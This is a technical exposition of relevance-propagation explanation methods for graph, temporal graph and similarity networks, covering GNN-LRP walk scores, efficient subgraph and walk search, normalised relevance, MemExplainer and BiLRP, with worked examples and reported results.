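$$R_{\mathcal{B}} = \Big( \prod_{e} \frac{\lambda_e^{n_e}}{n_e!} \Big) \, \frac{\partial^T f}{\prod_{e} \partial \lambda_e^{n_e}}$$

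Here $n_e$ is the number of times edge $e$ occurs in the bag, and both products run over the distinct edges in it. For the bag that contains $p$ and $q$, the second derivative and the relevance are both 2. For the bag that contains $p$ twice, the second derivative is 4, and dividing by $2!$ gives a relevance of 2.

A Taylor expansion normally has terms of many orders. Here only those of order $T$ remain, provided that the combine and readout functions are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, so that scaling their input by $t > 0$ scales their output by $t$. ReLU layers without biases meet both conditions. Each layer multiplies by $\Lambda$ once, so scaling the whole graph by $s$ gives

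$$f(s\Lambda) = s^T f(\Lambda)$$

The output is therefore positively homogeneous of degree $T$. Scaling the graph down never switches a neuron on or off, so the same polynomial applies from $\Lambda$ towards the origin, and all its terms have degree $T$. The reference point is $s\Lambda$, with $s$ shrinking to zero. Derivatives of order below $T$ are polynomials without a constant term, so they vanish in this limit, and derivatives of order above $T$ are zero everywhere. The terms of order $T$ then add up exactly to the output.

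The reference is in effect a graph in which all connections, including self-connections, have zero weight. The expansion is therefore a graph version of the one behind the plain LRP rule, which also uses the origin as its reference. In both cases, the reference is far from realistic inputs.

### From bags of edges to walks

High-order derivatives are hard to compute in a large network. Schnake and colleagues avoid them by giving each layer its own copy of $\Lambda$. The output is at least piecewise linear in each copy, so differentiating twice with respect to the same layer's copy gives zero. Only products with one edge from each layer remain, and consecutive edges must meet at a node, since otherwise no information could travel along them. Such an ordered sequence of edges is a walk, and it visits $T + 1$ nodes, counting repeats.

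The derivative with respect to an ordinary edge is the sum of the derivatives with respect to its copies. Each walk in a bag appears $\prod_e n_e!$ times in that sum. This cancels the factorials in the formula, so the relevance of a bag is the sum of the relevances of its walks. The example has 17 walks, each with relevance 1, grouped into ten bags. The letters below give a walk's nodes from the first layer to the last.

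| Edges in the bag | Walks | Relevance of the bag |
|---|---|---|
| A–A twice | AAA | 1 |
| B–B twice | BBB | 1 |
| C–C twice | CCC | 1 |
| A–B twice | ABA, BAB | 2 |
| B–C twice | BCB, CBC | 2 |
| A–A and A–B | AAB, BAA | 2 |
| B–B and A–B | ABB, BBA | 2 |
| B–B and B–C | BBC, CBB | 2 |
| C–C and B–C | BCC, CCB | 2 |
| A–B and B–C | ABC, CBA | 2 |

A walk contains more information than its bag of edges. For example, the walks AAB and BAA use the same edges, but in AAB the message passes from A to B in the second layer, and in BAA it passes from B to A in the first layer.

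Walks are also easier to compute, because the derivative of order $T$ becomes a chain of first derivatives. Schnake and colleagues call the resulting baseline GNN-GI, for Gradient × Input. It starts at the top layer and scores the last edge of a walk, from $L$ to $M$, then takes that score as the new output and attributes it to the edge before:

$$R_{LM} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^\star_{LM}} \, \lambda^\star_{LM}, \qquad R_{KLM} = \frac{\partial R_{LM}}{\partial \lambda^\star_{KL}} \, \lambda^\star_{KL}$$

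The star marks a layer's own copy of the edge. In the example, the edge from A to B in the second layer receives 2, because A's feature has the value 2 at that point. In the first layer, half of this comes from A's self-connection and half from the edge from B to A, so the walks AAB and BAB receive 1 each.

Like Gradient × Input in other networks, GNN-GI gives noisy scores in deep models, and its scores don't add up to the output when the network has biases. To limit the second problem, Schnake and colleagues trained their synthetic networks with only zero or negative biases, since a positive bias can produce output that can't be attributed to any edge.

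### The GNN-LRP rule

GNN-LRP keeps the nested structure and replaces each Gradient × Input step with an LRP step. For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK} \, h_j \, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K} \, h_{j'} \, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}} \, R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge}_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for neurons, meaning single entries of a node's feature vector.

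- $R_{kL\dots}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ of node $K$ has received along one particular continuation of the walk, from $K$ to $L$ and onwards to the output.
- The numerator is the contribution of neuron $j$ in node $J$ to neuron $k$: the connection strength, times the activation $h_j$, times the weight with the gamma rule's extra emphasis on positive values.
- The denominator adds up the same quantity over all neurons of all the nodes that send messages to $K$, including $K$ itself.
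- The outer sum covers the neurons of node $K$ only. Ordinary LRP would also sum over all the nodes that $J$ sends messages to.

The two methods differ only in that last restriction. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* describes it as keeping the node index rather than summing over nodes, so the score gains an index at each layer. At the first layer, summing over the starting node's neurons gives the relevance of the complete walk.

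In the example, node B contributes 7 to the output. Its inputs in the second layer are 2 from A, 3 from itself and 2 from C, so the partial walks AB, BB and CB receive 2, 3 and 2. The 2 for AB then divides equally between AAB and BAB, as it did with GNN-GI. Here $\gamma$ makes no difference because all the weights are positive, so the extra emphasis cancels between numerator and denominator.

The value of $\gamma$ matters when contributions have opposite signs. As in a feed-forward network, a larger $\gamma$ keeps contributions that nearly cancel from receiving scores far larger than their total. With $\gamma = 0$ in every layer, GNN-LRP is the same as GNN-GI.

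For larger values of $\gamma$, the scores no longer come from one Taylor expansion of the whole network. Schnake and colleagues justify them by deep Taylor decomposition, one neuron at a time. They write the relevance as $R_{kL\dots} = h_k c_{kL\dots}$ with a roughly constant factor $c_{kL\dots}$, expand over the connections, and check that the relevance one layer down again has the form $h_j c_{jKL\dots}$. This works only if they treat the connection between two nodes as a separate variable for each pair of neurons. With a single variable $\lambda_{JK}$, the gamma rule would apply its emphasis to the summed contribution of node $J$, the activation $h_j$ would no longer factor out, and the induction could not continue past one layer. Feed-forward networks are justified by the same kind of induction, so the doubts Sixt and Landgraf raised about it also apply here.

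### Computing one walk with masks

The rule doesn't need a hand-written backward pass. Schnake and colleagues rewrite each layer so that its values stay the same but automatic differentiation, which normally returns gradients, returns relevance instead. For a GCN layer with aggregated features $Z_t$ and weights $W_t$, the steps are

$$\begin{aligned}
P_t &= Z_t W_t^{\wedge} \\
Q_t &= P_t \odot \big[\max(0, Z_t W_t) \oslash P_t\big]_{\text{const}} \\
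H_t &= Q_t \odot M_K + [Q_t]_{\text{const}} \odot (1 - M_K)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\odot$ and $\oslash$ denote entrywise multiplication and division. The first line computes the weighted sums with the gamma rule's weights. The second multiplies them by a ratio that restores the layer's true output. It detaches this ratio, which holds it constant in the backward pass, as MambaLRP does with parts of its model. The third line applies a mask $M_K$, which is 1 for the neurons of node $K$ and 0 elsewhere. The values of the other nodes still reach the next layer, but no derivative flows back through them.

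One mask per layer specifies a walk. The walk's relevance is the derivative of the output with respect to the starting node's features, multiplied by those features and summed. Removing the mask from a layer sums the relevance of the walks through all the nodes at that layer. In the example, AAB and ABB, the walks that start at A and end at B, have a joint relevance of 2, and removing the middle mask gives this sum in a single pass.

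Covering every walk this way takes one forward and backward pass per walk. The three-node path has 17 walks with two layers, 41 with three and 19,601 with ten. A survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), judged walks a better match for graph networks than nodes or edges because they correspond to the flow of messages, but it criticised the amount of computation required and warned that the method's approximations may be inaccurate. Later algorithms need less computation. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) sums the relevance of the walks inside a subgraph in one pass, while *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) and *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) search for the most relevant walks.

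### Which graph networks the rule covers

Schnake and colleagues give explicit rules for three types of network. The GCN rule is the one above. In a GIN, the rule first passes relevance through the combine network by ordinary LRP, then divides it among the neighbours, feature by feature, in proportion to $\lambda_{JK} h_j$. Spectral networks use several connection matrices, each with its own weights. Their rule sums the contributions from all the matrices and applies the gamma emphasis to the product of connection and weight.

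The method also extends to GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, to neural fingerprints for molecules, and to image classifiers such as VGG-16, if one treats the image as a lattice of pixels with edges between neighbours. In principle, the nodes and edges can differ from layer to layer. The output still has to suit the derivation. For instance, a molecule's dipole moment is the length of a vector, so Schnake and colleagues first had to replace it with a linear quantity.

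SchNet, a network that predicts the properties of molecules, represents the connection between two atoms as a vector that a small network computes from their distance. SchNet lacks the sequence of ReLU, linear layer and ReLU for which the gamma rule was made, so Schnake and colleagues could use only the plain rule, under which GNN-LRP and GNN-GI give identical scores. The explanation still separates single atoms from chains of atoms, but it has no protection against noisy gradients. This probably matters less for their SchNet, which had three interaction layers, than it would for a network as deep as VGG-16.

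Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, used a generalised gamma rule to extend GNN-LRP to PaiNN and SO3Net, two newer molecular networks whose features also encode directions in space. These networks use SiLU activations instead of ReLUs, so the first-order expansion at each neuron is only approximate. The relevances therefore don't add up to the predicted energy, and Bonneau and colleagues report them without a unit of energy. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* also studies PaiNN but presents the walk scores as an exact decomposition of the output. It is safer to treat the scores as approximate, since the proof of exactness assumes piecewise linear functions.

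### What is lost when walks become nodes or edges

Few people want to read thousands of walk scores, so most users add them up into scores for nodes or edges. Adding up the scores of all walks that start at the same node gives the ordinary LRP scores, which are 5, 7 and 5 in the example. Schnake and colleagues note that this sum reproduces an earlier node-based method by Pope and colleagues. To score edges, one can split each walk's relevance equally among its steps. The edges A–B and B–C then receive 5 each, and the self-connections of A, B and C receive 2, 3 and 2.

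Both summaries conserve the total of 17, but they poorly estimate how much a part of the graph contributes. Suppose we delete some nodes and rerun the network on the rest, leaving the remaining connections unchanged. The table compares the new output with three estimates: the sum over walks that stay within the remaining nodes, the sum of the remaining edges' scores, and the sum of the remaining nodes' scores.

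| Remaining nodes | New output | From walks | From edges | From nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The node scores are least accurate for A and C because they still include all the relevance that passed through B, even though B has been removed. The edge scores are closer, but they keep half the relevance of every two-step walk that used one remaining edge and one deleted edge. Schnake and colleagues use sums of this kind to choose which nodes to add or remove in their deletion tests.

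The walk estimate is exact here because the network is linear. In a network with ReLUs, deleting a node can switch neurons on or off elsewhere, so the sum over the walks inside a subgraph describes that subgraph in its original surroundings. Bonneau and colleagues consider this an advantage because the traditional way of breaking an energy into interactions evaluates pairs and triplets of particles in isolation, which gave noisy, uninformative terms for their liquids.

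Measuring an interaction by summing over walks requires deciding which walks to count. The eight walks within A and B include AAA and BBB, which never use the edge between the two nodes, so only six of the eight units involve both. Bonneau and colleagues define a pair's contribution as the sum over walks that visit only those two particles. Their formula, as written, also includes walks that stay on one particle, so it would give 8 here rather than 6. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* prefers an inclusive measure, which counts every walk that passes through both atoms, even if it also visits others. The two approaches differ most for nodes without a direct connection. Every walk between A and C passes through B, so a measure restricted to walks within the pair gives zero for their interaction, while the inclusive measure counts ABC and CBA.

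Xiong and colleagues illustrate what single-atom scores miss with a network that predicted whether a molecule causes mutations. The strongest evidence was a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to a ring of carbon atoms, a combination chemists know as a warning sign. Single-atom scores had to divide the effect among the atoms, as though each were harmful by itself. The walk scores assigned much of it jointly to carbon-nitrogen and nitrogen-oxygen pairs.

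## Computing the relevance of walks and subgraphs without listing every walk

The number of walks in a graph network grows exponentially with depth, because each layer extends every walk in several ways. On the path A–B–C, a walk at A or C can continue to two nodes and a walk at B to three, so each extra layer multiplies the number of walks by about 2.4. If a subgraph has $n$ nodes that are all connected to each other, the factor is $n$, and a network with $T$ layers has $n^{T+1}$ walks, or 390,625 for five nodes and seven layers.

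Computing the relevance of each walk separately mostly repeats the same calculations, since many walks share most of their steps. Ping Xiong and colleagues used this overlap in two conference papers, one from 2022 on subgraphs and one from 2023 on individual walks.

### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

If a walk follows one particular neuron in each node, its GNN-LRP relevance is the relevance of the last neuron multiplied by the share that each neuron passes to the next one down. Xiong and colleagues point out that the probability of a path through a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state, has the same form. Sum-product message passing, an established algorithm for such chains, uses the distributive law $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. It adds up everything that arrives at a node before moving on, so it computes shared factors only once.

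For a subgraph $S$, this gives the rule

$$R_j = \sum_{K \in S} \sum_{k \in K} q_{jk} \, R_k$$

where $q_{jk}$ is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that GNN-LRP gives to neuron $j$ in the layer below. The outer sum, over the nodes in $S$, is the only change from the rule for a single walk.

For the subgraph of A and B in the three-node example, the pass starts at the top layer with a relevance of 5 for A and 7 for B, and discards C's 5. One layer down, A's 5 splits into 2 for A and 3 for B, and B's 7 splits into 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The pass discards C's 2, which leaves A with 4 and B with 6. In the last step, A's 4 splits equally between A and B, and B's 6 splits equally among all three nodes. A and B end with 4 each, and their total of 8 matches the sum over the eight walks.

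The masks that select a single walk can also select a subgraph. If every layer's mask is 1 for the nodes in $S$ and 0 for the others, one forward and one backward pass compute the total relevance of all walks that stay within $S$. Computation grows in proportion to $T n^2$, as it does for an ordinary prediction. Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on a CPU for subgraphs of five nodes.

| Graphs | Layers | Walk by walk | Single pass |
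|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs with an attached shape | 3 | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Random graphs with an attached shape | 5 | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Random graphs with an attached shape | 7 | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| Molecules (Mutagenicity dataset) | 3 | 4.3 s | 0.027 s |
| Sentences as grammar trees | 3 | 316 s | 0.030 s |
| Reddit discussions, about 430 users each | 5 | failed | 0.195 s |

The two approaches give the same results, so the faster one is no less accurate. Fast subgraph sums also make it practical to isolate interactions by subtracting the relevance of smaller subgraphs from that of a larger one. Xiong and colleagues used this method to separate the joint effects of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms in their mutagenicity example.

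### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

A subgraph can matter in two ways. The network may give nearly the same output for the subgraph alone, or its output may change sharply when someone deletes the subgraph. The sum over inside walks addresses only the first, because it ignores any walk that steps outside even once. Xiong and colleagues therefore proposed a generalised score that also counts those walks, at a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

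$$R_\alpha^S = \sum_{\text{walks that visit } S} \alpha^{\,n_{\text{out}}} \, R_{\text{walk}}$$

Here $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of positions in the walk that lie outside $S$. In the example, eight walks stay within A and B, five visit C once, and three visit C twice while still touching A or B. The score is therefore $8 + 5\alpha + 3\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0$ it is 8, which equals the output of the network on A and B alone. At $\alpha = 1$ it is 16, which equals the drop in output from 17 to 1 when only C remains. In a network with ReLUs, both equalities would be approximate.

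The computation again needs only masks, which now have the value $\alpha$ for nodes outside $S$. The result also includes walks that never enter $S$, so the method computes their relevance in a second pass, multiplies it by $\alpha^{T+1}$ and subtracts it.

The best discount depended on the data. On the random graphs with an attached shape, values near zero ranked the shape's nodes most accurately, as expected, since everything outside the shape is random. On molecules and sentences, other values often did better, whether the researchers built up a graph from its most relevant nodes or removed nodes. With the best discount for each method, the walk-based scores beat three baselines in six of eight comparisons. The baselines were gradient heatmaps, class activation maps and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges. These results are somewhat optimistic because Xiong and colleagues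 had no procedure for choosing the discount $\alpha$ in advance.

### Searching for the most relevant walks

A subgraph score doesn't show the route that information took. To find the most relevant walk, *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* replaces the sum at each step with a maximum. The algorithm stores only the best continuation towards the output for each neuron, then reads off the best complete walk at the end. This is the max-product algorithm, which engineers have long used to find the most probable path through a Markov chain.

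The algorithm works for probabilities because they are never negative. If $a$ is positive, the larger of $ab$ and $ac$ comes from the larger of $b$ and $c$, so the algorithm can safely discard the smaller one. But if $a = -2$, $b = 1$ and $c = -3$, the algorithm would discard $c$, even though $ac = 6$ is larger than $ab = -2$. The 2023 method therefore searches for the walks with the largest absolute relevance and then drops the negative ones.

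This requires finding more than one walk. To find the second best, the algorithm groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first differ from the best one and takes the best walk from each group. It repeats this until it has enough positive walks, reusing most of the earlier calculations. In ten molecules, more than half of the top neuron-level walks were positive with $\gamma$ of at least 0.2, so a search for $K$ positive walks usually had to find fewer than $2K$ walks. The overhead can be much larger, as in one synthetic graph where the 64 strongest walks were all negative.

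The search is exact for walks through single neurons. On a small synthetic graph, it found the top 100 walks in the correct order in 3.4 seconds, whereas checking every walk took over three hours.

Walks through nodes are harder because each one sums over many neurons. Suppose node J has two neurons, and a continuation through K would give them relevances of 5 and 0, while one through L would give them 3 and 3. L has the larger total, but K is the better choice if the node below J draws its relevance only from J's first neuron. The algorithm doesn't have this information when it chooses, so it picks the continuation with the larger total. That is safe if all neurons in a node pass their relevance down in similar proportions.

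In the paper's tests on four datasets, this cosine similarity averaged above 0.8, where 1 means identical proportions. Checked against an exhaustive search on ten graphs per dataset, the approximation was generally accurate with $\gamma$ of at least 0.2 but poor with the plain rule. Its accuracy is not guaranteed for other networks or rules.

In a larger test, the researchers simulated an infection spreading through 1,000 people over four time steps and trained a four-layer graph network to predict who would be infected. The network was right 82.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the simulation. The five most relevant walks included the true chain of infection with a recall of 94.2%. Two simpler methods that joined high-scoring edges into chains did clearly worse. Finding the single best walk took 0.14 seconds and finding the best 1,000 took 86 seconds, while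 evaluating all walks would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

### Relevance as a normalised measure

The comparison with Markov chains also suggests a way to define relevance for parts of a network other than nodes and subgraphs. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, treat relevance like a probability distribution over walks, except that it can be negative. All walks together have a relevance of 1, and a set of neurons in one or more layers has the relevance of all walks that pass through it:

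$$R(n_0, \dots, n_T) = R(n_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} R(n_{t-1} \mid n_t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the neuron that the walk visits in layer $t$, and $R(n_{t-1} \mid n_t)$ is the share of its relevance that $n_t$ passes down to $n_{t-1}$. In the three-node example, B has relevance 7/17 in the last layer. The walks that reach it from A have joint relevance 2/17, so the conditional relevance of A given B is 2/7. Subgraph GNN-LRP is the case where one specifies the same nodes in every layer.

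The method turns contributions into shares by dividing them by their sum. The sum of the contributions into each neuron must be positive, and so must the sum of the output relevances. Inactive ReLU neurons often break the first condition, but this is harmless under the plain rule because they receive no relevance. If a classifier gives its two classes raw scores of 2 and −3, the output sum is negative and the definition fails. The experiments avoid this by explaining one output neuron at a time. Normalising also removes the size of the output from the explanation, so the shares total 1 whether the prediction is strong or weak.

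Xiong and colleagues tested whether joint relevance predicts interactions between layers. For two groups of neurons, they switched off each group separately and then both together, and measured the part of the effect that depended on both. In a small digit classifier, this interaction effect had a correlation with joint relevance of 0.95 for pairs of neurons and 0.45 for triples. The best baseline for pairs, which added the neurons' separate LRP scores, reached 0.46. For channels in VGG-16, the correlations were 0.53 for joint relevance and 0.04 for the best baseline. The baselines score each neuron separately or remove the whole group at once, so one would expect them to miss interactions. When the researchers grouped VGG-16's activations into clusters, the gap narrowed, with 0.40 for joint relevance and 0.34 for the best baseline.

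They also trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the label. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80, while unnormalised relevance exploded at the early steps. This result is weak evidence about ordinary LRP, because the unnormalised version used a setting that does not conserve relevance. That setting weights positive contributions by 1.5 and ignores negative ones, and a factor of 1.5 per step grows to more than 3,000 over 20 steps.

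### Tracing predictions to past events

Temporal graph networks combine recurrent and graph models, the two kinds covered so far. Their input is a series of timed events between nodes, such as contacts between people. Each node has a memory, which a recurrent cell updates using a message computed from each event that involves the node. An embedding stage then combines the memories of neighbouring nodes to make a prediction. Earlier explainers treated the final memories as fixed, so they couldn't trace a prediction back to the events that had shaped those memories.

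Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) extended the normalised measure to these networks by defining relevance separately within each module and multiplying the results along the chain. They demonstrated this on an LSTM, but the networks they tested used GRU cells, with the signal-take-all rule for gates. An event's score is the relevance of all walks that pass through its messages or reach its features in the embedding stage. A walk can pass through the messages of several events, so the scores overlap and don't add up to the output.

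Relevance propagation was tested on a simulated epidemic among 500 people by measuring how often the top-ranked contacts included a complete chain from an initial carrier to the person in question. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.35 for removing events one at a time and 0.06 for TGNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of events that preserves the prediction. Using only the relevance from the embedding stage lowered the score to 0.10, so nearly all the useful information was in the memory updates. Counting only the relevance that reached the events' own features gave 0.56.

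The method can also score several events jointly. In one case, one of the three links in an infection chain had negative relevance when scored separately, but the three links together ranked first among all sets of three. Their joint relevance was 1.13. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1 because walks elsewhere with negative relevance offset the excess.

A second simulation planted groups of colluding users in a social network. The events ranked highest by the new scores had a precision of 0.87, against 0.71 for removing events one at a time. One-at-a-time removal tends to fail when a network contains two such groups, because either group alone is enough for the prediction. On a real dataset of 468,558 political events, the new scores did better than Gradient × Input when the researchers removed the top events (0.098 against 0.003, higher being better) but slightly worse when they added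 them to an empty graph (0.173 against 0.198). An explanation took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 for Gradient × Input and an estimated 325 days for removing every event in turn.

*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemExplainer, a rival method that also uses LRP. It first divides the raw output score among recent events and the nodes' memories. It then works backwards through the memory updates, dividing each memory's share among the previous memories and the event that triggered the update. In a complete decomposition, the events' separate contributions add up to the raw score.

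MemExplainer chooses a set of events whose total contribution implies nearly the same probability as the original prediction, rather than simply the events with the largest contributions. Suppose four events contribute 3, 2, −1 and −2, for a raw score of 2. The two largest add up to 5, which would imply far too confident a prediction, while 3 and −1 add up to exactly 2. A selected event may therefore be evidence against the prediction.

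Liu and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, covering link prediction, node properties and the recognition of human actions in video. They kept only the selected events and measured how much the predicted probability changed. It changed least with MemExplainer on every dataset, compared with TGNNExplainer and three other methods, and the lead over the runner-up was statistically significant in about three quarters of the comparisons. Tracing back through more updates did not always help. As the depth increased from 2 to 10 updates, results on two datasets improved and then worsened, and on two others shallow tracing worked better. The main tests stopped at a depth of 5, which can leave some relevance in older memories. Even at a depth of 10, an explanation took at most six seconds.

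Neither group compared its method with the other's, and their tests use different criteria. The epidemic simulation has a known answer, and a method scores well by finding the whole chain of events. On Liu and colleagues' measure, a method scores well if it finds any small set of events that reproduces the prediction, even if that set leaves out part of the chain.

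## Attributing a similarity score to pairs of features

A similarity model takes two inputs and returns a single number, which is high when the model treats them as alike. Image search, face identification and the matching of captions to pictures all rely on such models. A network called an encoder turns each input into a list of $h$ numbers, its embedding, and the score is the dot product of the two embeddings:

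$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x) \, \phi_m(x')$$

Here $\phi_m(x)$ is entry $m$ of the embedding of $x$. A Siamese model uses the same encoder for both inputs, while a dual encoder can use different ones, such as one for images and one for text. Many models rescale each embedding to length 1 so that the score is a cosine, but the derivations below need the plain dot product.

Take the inputs $x = (1, 2)$ and $x' = (3, 1)$, and a single embedding dimension that adds up the features. The embeddings are 3 and 4, so the similarity is 12. Multiplying out $(1 + 2)(3 + 1)$ gives four terms:

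| | $x'_1 = 3$ | $x'_2 = 1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Setting either $x_2$ or $x'_1$ to zero removes the term of 6. Gradient × Input gives each feature its full row or column sum, so it counts every term twice and the scores add up to 24, twice the similarity score. The same double counting occurs with gated products.

Halving those scores would restore the total, but two separate heatmaps still couldn't show which features the model matched with each other. Suppose both inputs are $(1, 1)$. One model uses the two features as its embedding, and another uses the single dimension $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both models give a similarity of 2, and in both, the pair terms in every row and column sum to 1. But the first model matches each feature only with its counterpart, giving pair terms of 1, 0, 0 and 1, while the second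 matches each feature equally with both features of the other input, giving four terms of 0.5.

### Hessian × Product

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend this decomposition to deep networks. For a linear encoder with weight matrix $W$, the term for features $i$ and $i'$ is $x_i x'_{i'} \sum_m W_{mi} W_{mi'}$. For a nonlinear encoder, they assume that $\phi$ is positively homogeneous of degree 1, which holds for ReLU networks without biases, and expand the similarity around $(\varepsilon x, \varepsilon x')$, with $\varepsilon$ almost zero.

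- The value at the reference point is $\varepsilon^2 y(x, x')$, which vanishes.
- Each first-order term multiplies the gradient of one embedding by the value of the other. That value has shrunk to $\varepsilon \, \phi_m(x')$ or $\varepsilon \, \phi_m(x)$, so these terms vanish too.
- The second-order terms that pair a feature of $x$ with a feature of $x'$ multiply two gradients. Scaling the input of a homogeneous function doesn't change its gradient, so these terms survive. Terms that pair two features of the same input are zero, because a ReLU encoder is piecewise linear.

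The result is the Hessian × Product method, named after the matrix of second derivatives:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i \, x'_{i'} \, \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \, \partial x'_{i'}} = \sum_m \Big( x_i \frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i} \Big) \Big( x'_{i'} \frac{\partial \phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}} \Big)$$

Each bracket is the Gradient × Input score of one embedding entry. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the first bracket sums to $\phi_m(x)$ over all features and the second to $\phi_m(x')$, so the pair scores sum to the similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the formula multiplies the noise from one input by the noise from the other.

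### Propagating relevance to pairs of neurons

BiLRP, the main contribution of Eberle and colleagues, replaces the derivatives with propagation rules. It assigns relevance to pairs of neurons, one from each input's pass through the network. At the top, a pair that represents the same embedding entry receives the product of its two activations, and every other pair receives zero. The relevance $R_{kk'}$ of a pair then moves down to pairs in the layer below:

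$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k, k'} \frac{a_j \, a_{j'} \, \rho(w_{jk}) \, \rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j, j'} a_j \, a_{j'} \, \rho(w_{jk}) \, \rho(w_{j'k'})} \, R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

The rule comes from a second-order deep Taylor decomposition that models relevance as $\hat{R}_{kk'} = a_k a_{k'} c_{kk'}$ and treats $c_{kk'}$ as constant. The root point lies where both neurons have just reached zero. The method reaches it by lowering all activations in proportion to their size, but lowering those with positive weights faster by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. Every first-order term has the value of one of the two neurons as a factor, so it is zero at this point, and only the terms for pairs remain. Max-pooling and min-pooling layers are also homogeneous, and for them the rule uses derivatives in place of weights.

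To see the effect of $\gamma$, let both inputs pass through one neuron with weights 3 and −1. The first input, $(1, 2)$, contributes 3 and −2, so its embedding is 1. The second, $(1, 1)$, contributes 3 and −1, so its embedding is 2. The similarity is the product of the two embeddings, $1 \times 2 = 2$.

| Pair | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x'_1$ | 9 | 3.6 |
| $x_1, x'_2$ | −3 | −0.6 |
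| $x_2, x'_1$ | −6 | −1.2 |
| $x_2, x'_2$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the largest pair score is more than four times the similarity, because the pair score multiplies the effects of near-cancellation in the two inputs. The last pair has a positive score even though both features lowered their embeddings. A positive pair score can therefore mean that the inputs share something that lowers the neuron's output.

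### One LRP pass per embedding dimension

Few networks are small enough to track every pair of neurons. A layer with 100,000 neurons has ten billion pairs. Eberle and colleagues avoid this by showing that the rule splits into ordinary LRP passes. The denominator is a sum over $j$ times a sum over $j'$, so the whole fraction is a product $q_{jk} \, q_{j'k'}$, where $q_{jk}$ is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that the ordinary gamma rule gives to neuron $j$. If the relevance in one layer has the form $R_{kk'} = \sum_m R_{km} R_{k'm}$, the relevance in the layer below is

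$$R_{jj'} = \sum_m \Big( \sum_k q_{jk} \, R_{km} \Big) \Big( \sum_{k'} q_{j'k'} \, R_{k'm} \Big)$$

Each bracket is the gamma rule for a single input. The top layer has the required form, with one term per embedding entry, so every layer has it:

$$\text{BiLRP}(y, x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, ordinary LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first input and 2.4 and −0.4 for the second. Multiplying each value for the first input by each value for the second gives the four numbers in the last column of the table.

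The computation per layer falls from the square of the number of neurons to the number of neurons times $2h$, which is still a lot if the embedding is large. Eberle and colleagues studied the last feature layer of VGG-16, which has 8,192 entries for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, so an explanation would take 16,384 backward passes. They reduced this to 200 by appending a random linear layer that projects the embedding to 100 dimensions. They found the resulting explanations detailed enough. Strictly, BiLRP then explains the projected model, whose dot products only approximate the original ones. With Gaussian weights and 100 dimensions, the typical error is at least a tenth of the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

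The LRP passes for one input don't depend on the other input, so one can store and reuse them. Explaining all the pairs among 1,000 documents takes only $1{,}000 \times h$ passes, followed by outer products. Eberle and colleagues note that other attribution methods could replace LRP in this scheme, but it would then lose the deep Taylor interpretation.

### What Eberle and colleagues proved

Three propositions connect the method to the similarity score and to the baseline.

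1. *Conservation.* In a ReLU network with zero biases, the pair scores sum to $y(x, x')$.
2. *Reduction.* With $\gamma = 0$ in every layer, BiLRP gives the same scores as Hessian × Product. The proof covers the same homogeneous networks.
3. *Product form.* In every layer, the relevance has the form $R_{jj'} = a_j a_{j'} c_{jj'}$, where $c_{jj'}$ is locally approximately constant.

Biases weaken conservation more in a similarity model than in a classifier, because the fractions preserved for the two inputs multiply. If biases absorb a tenth of an embedding entry for each input, the feature pairs account for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of that entry's contribution to the score.

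The third proposition, which is meant to justify the relevance model, is weaker than the other two. It rests on the same informal argument as in ordinary deep Taylor decomposition, with no bound on how much $c_{jj'}$ can vary. Sixt and Landgraf's objections to deep Taylor decomposition therefore also apply to BiLRP.

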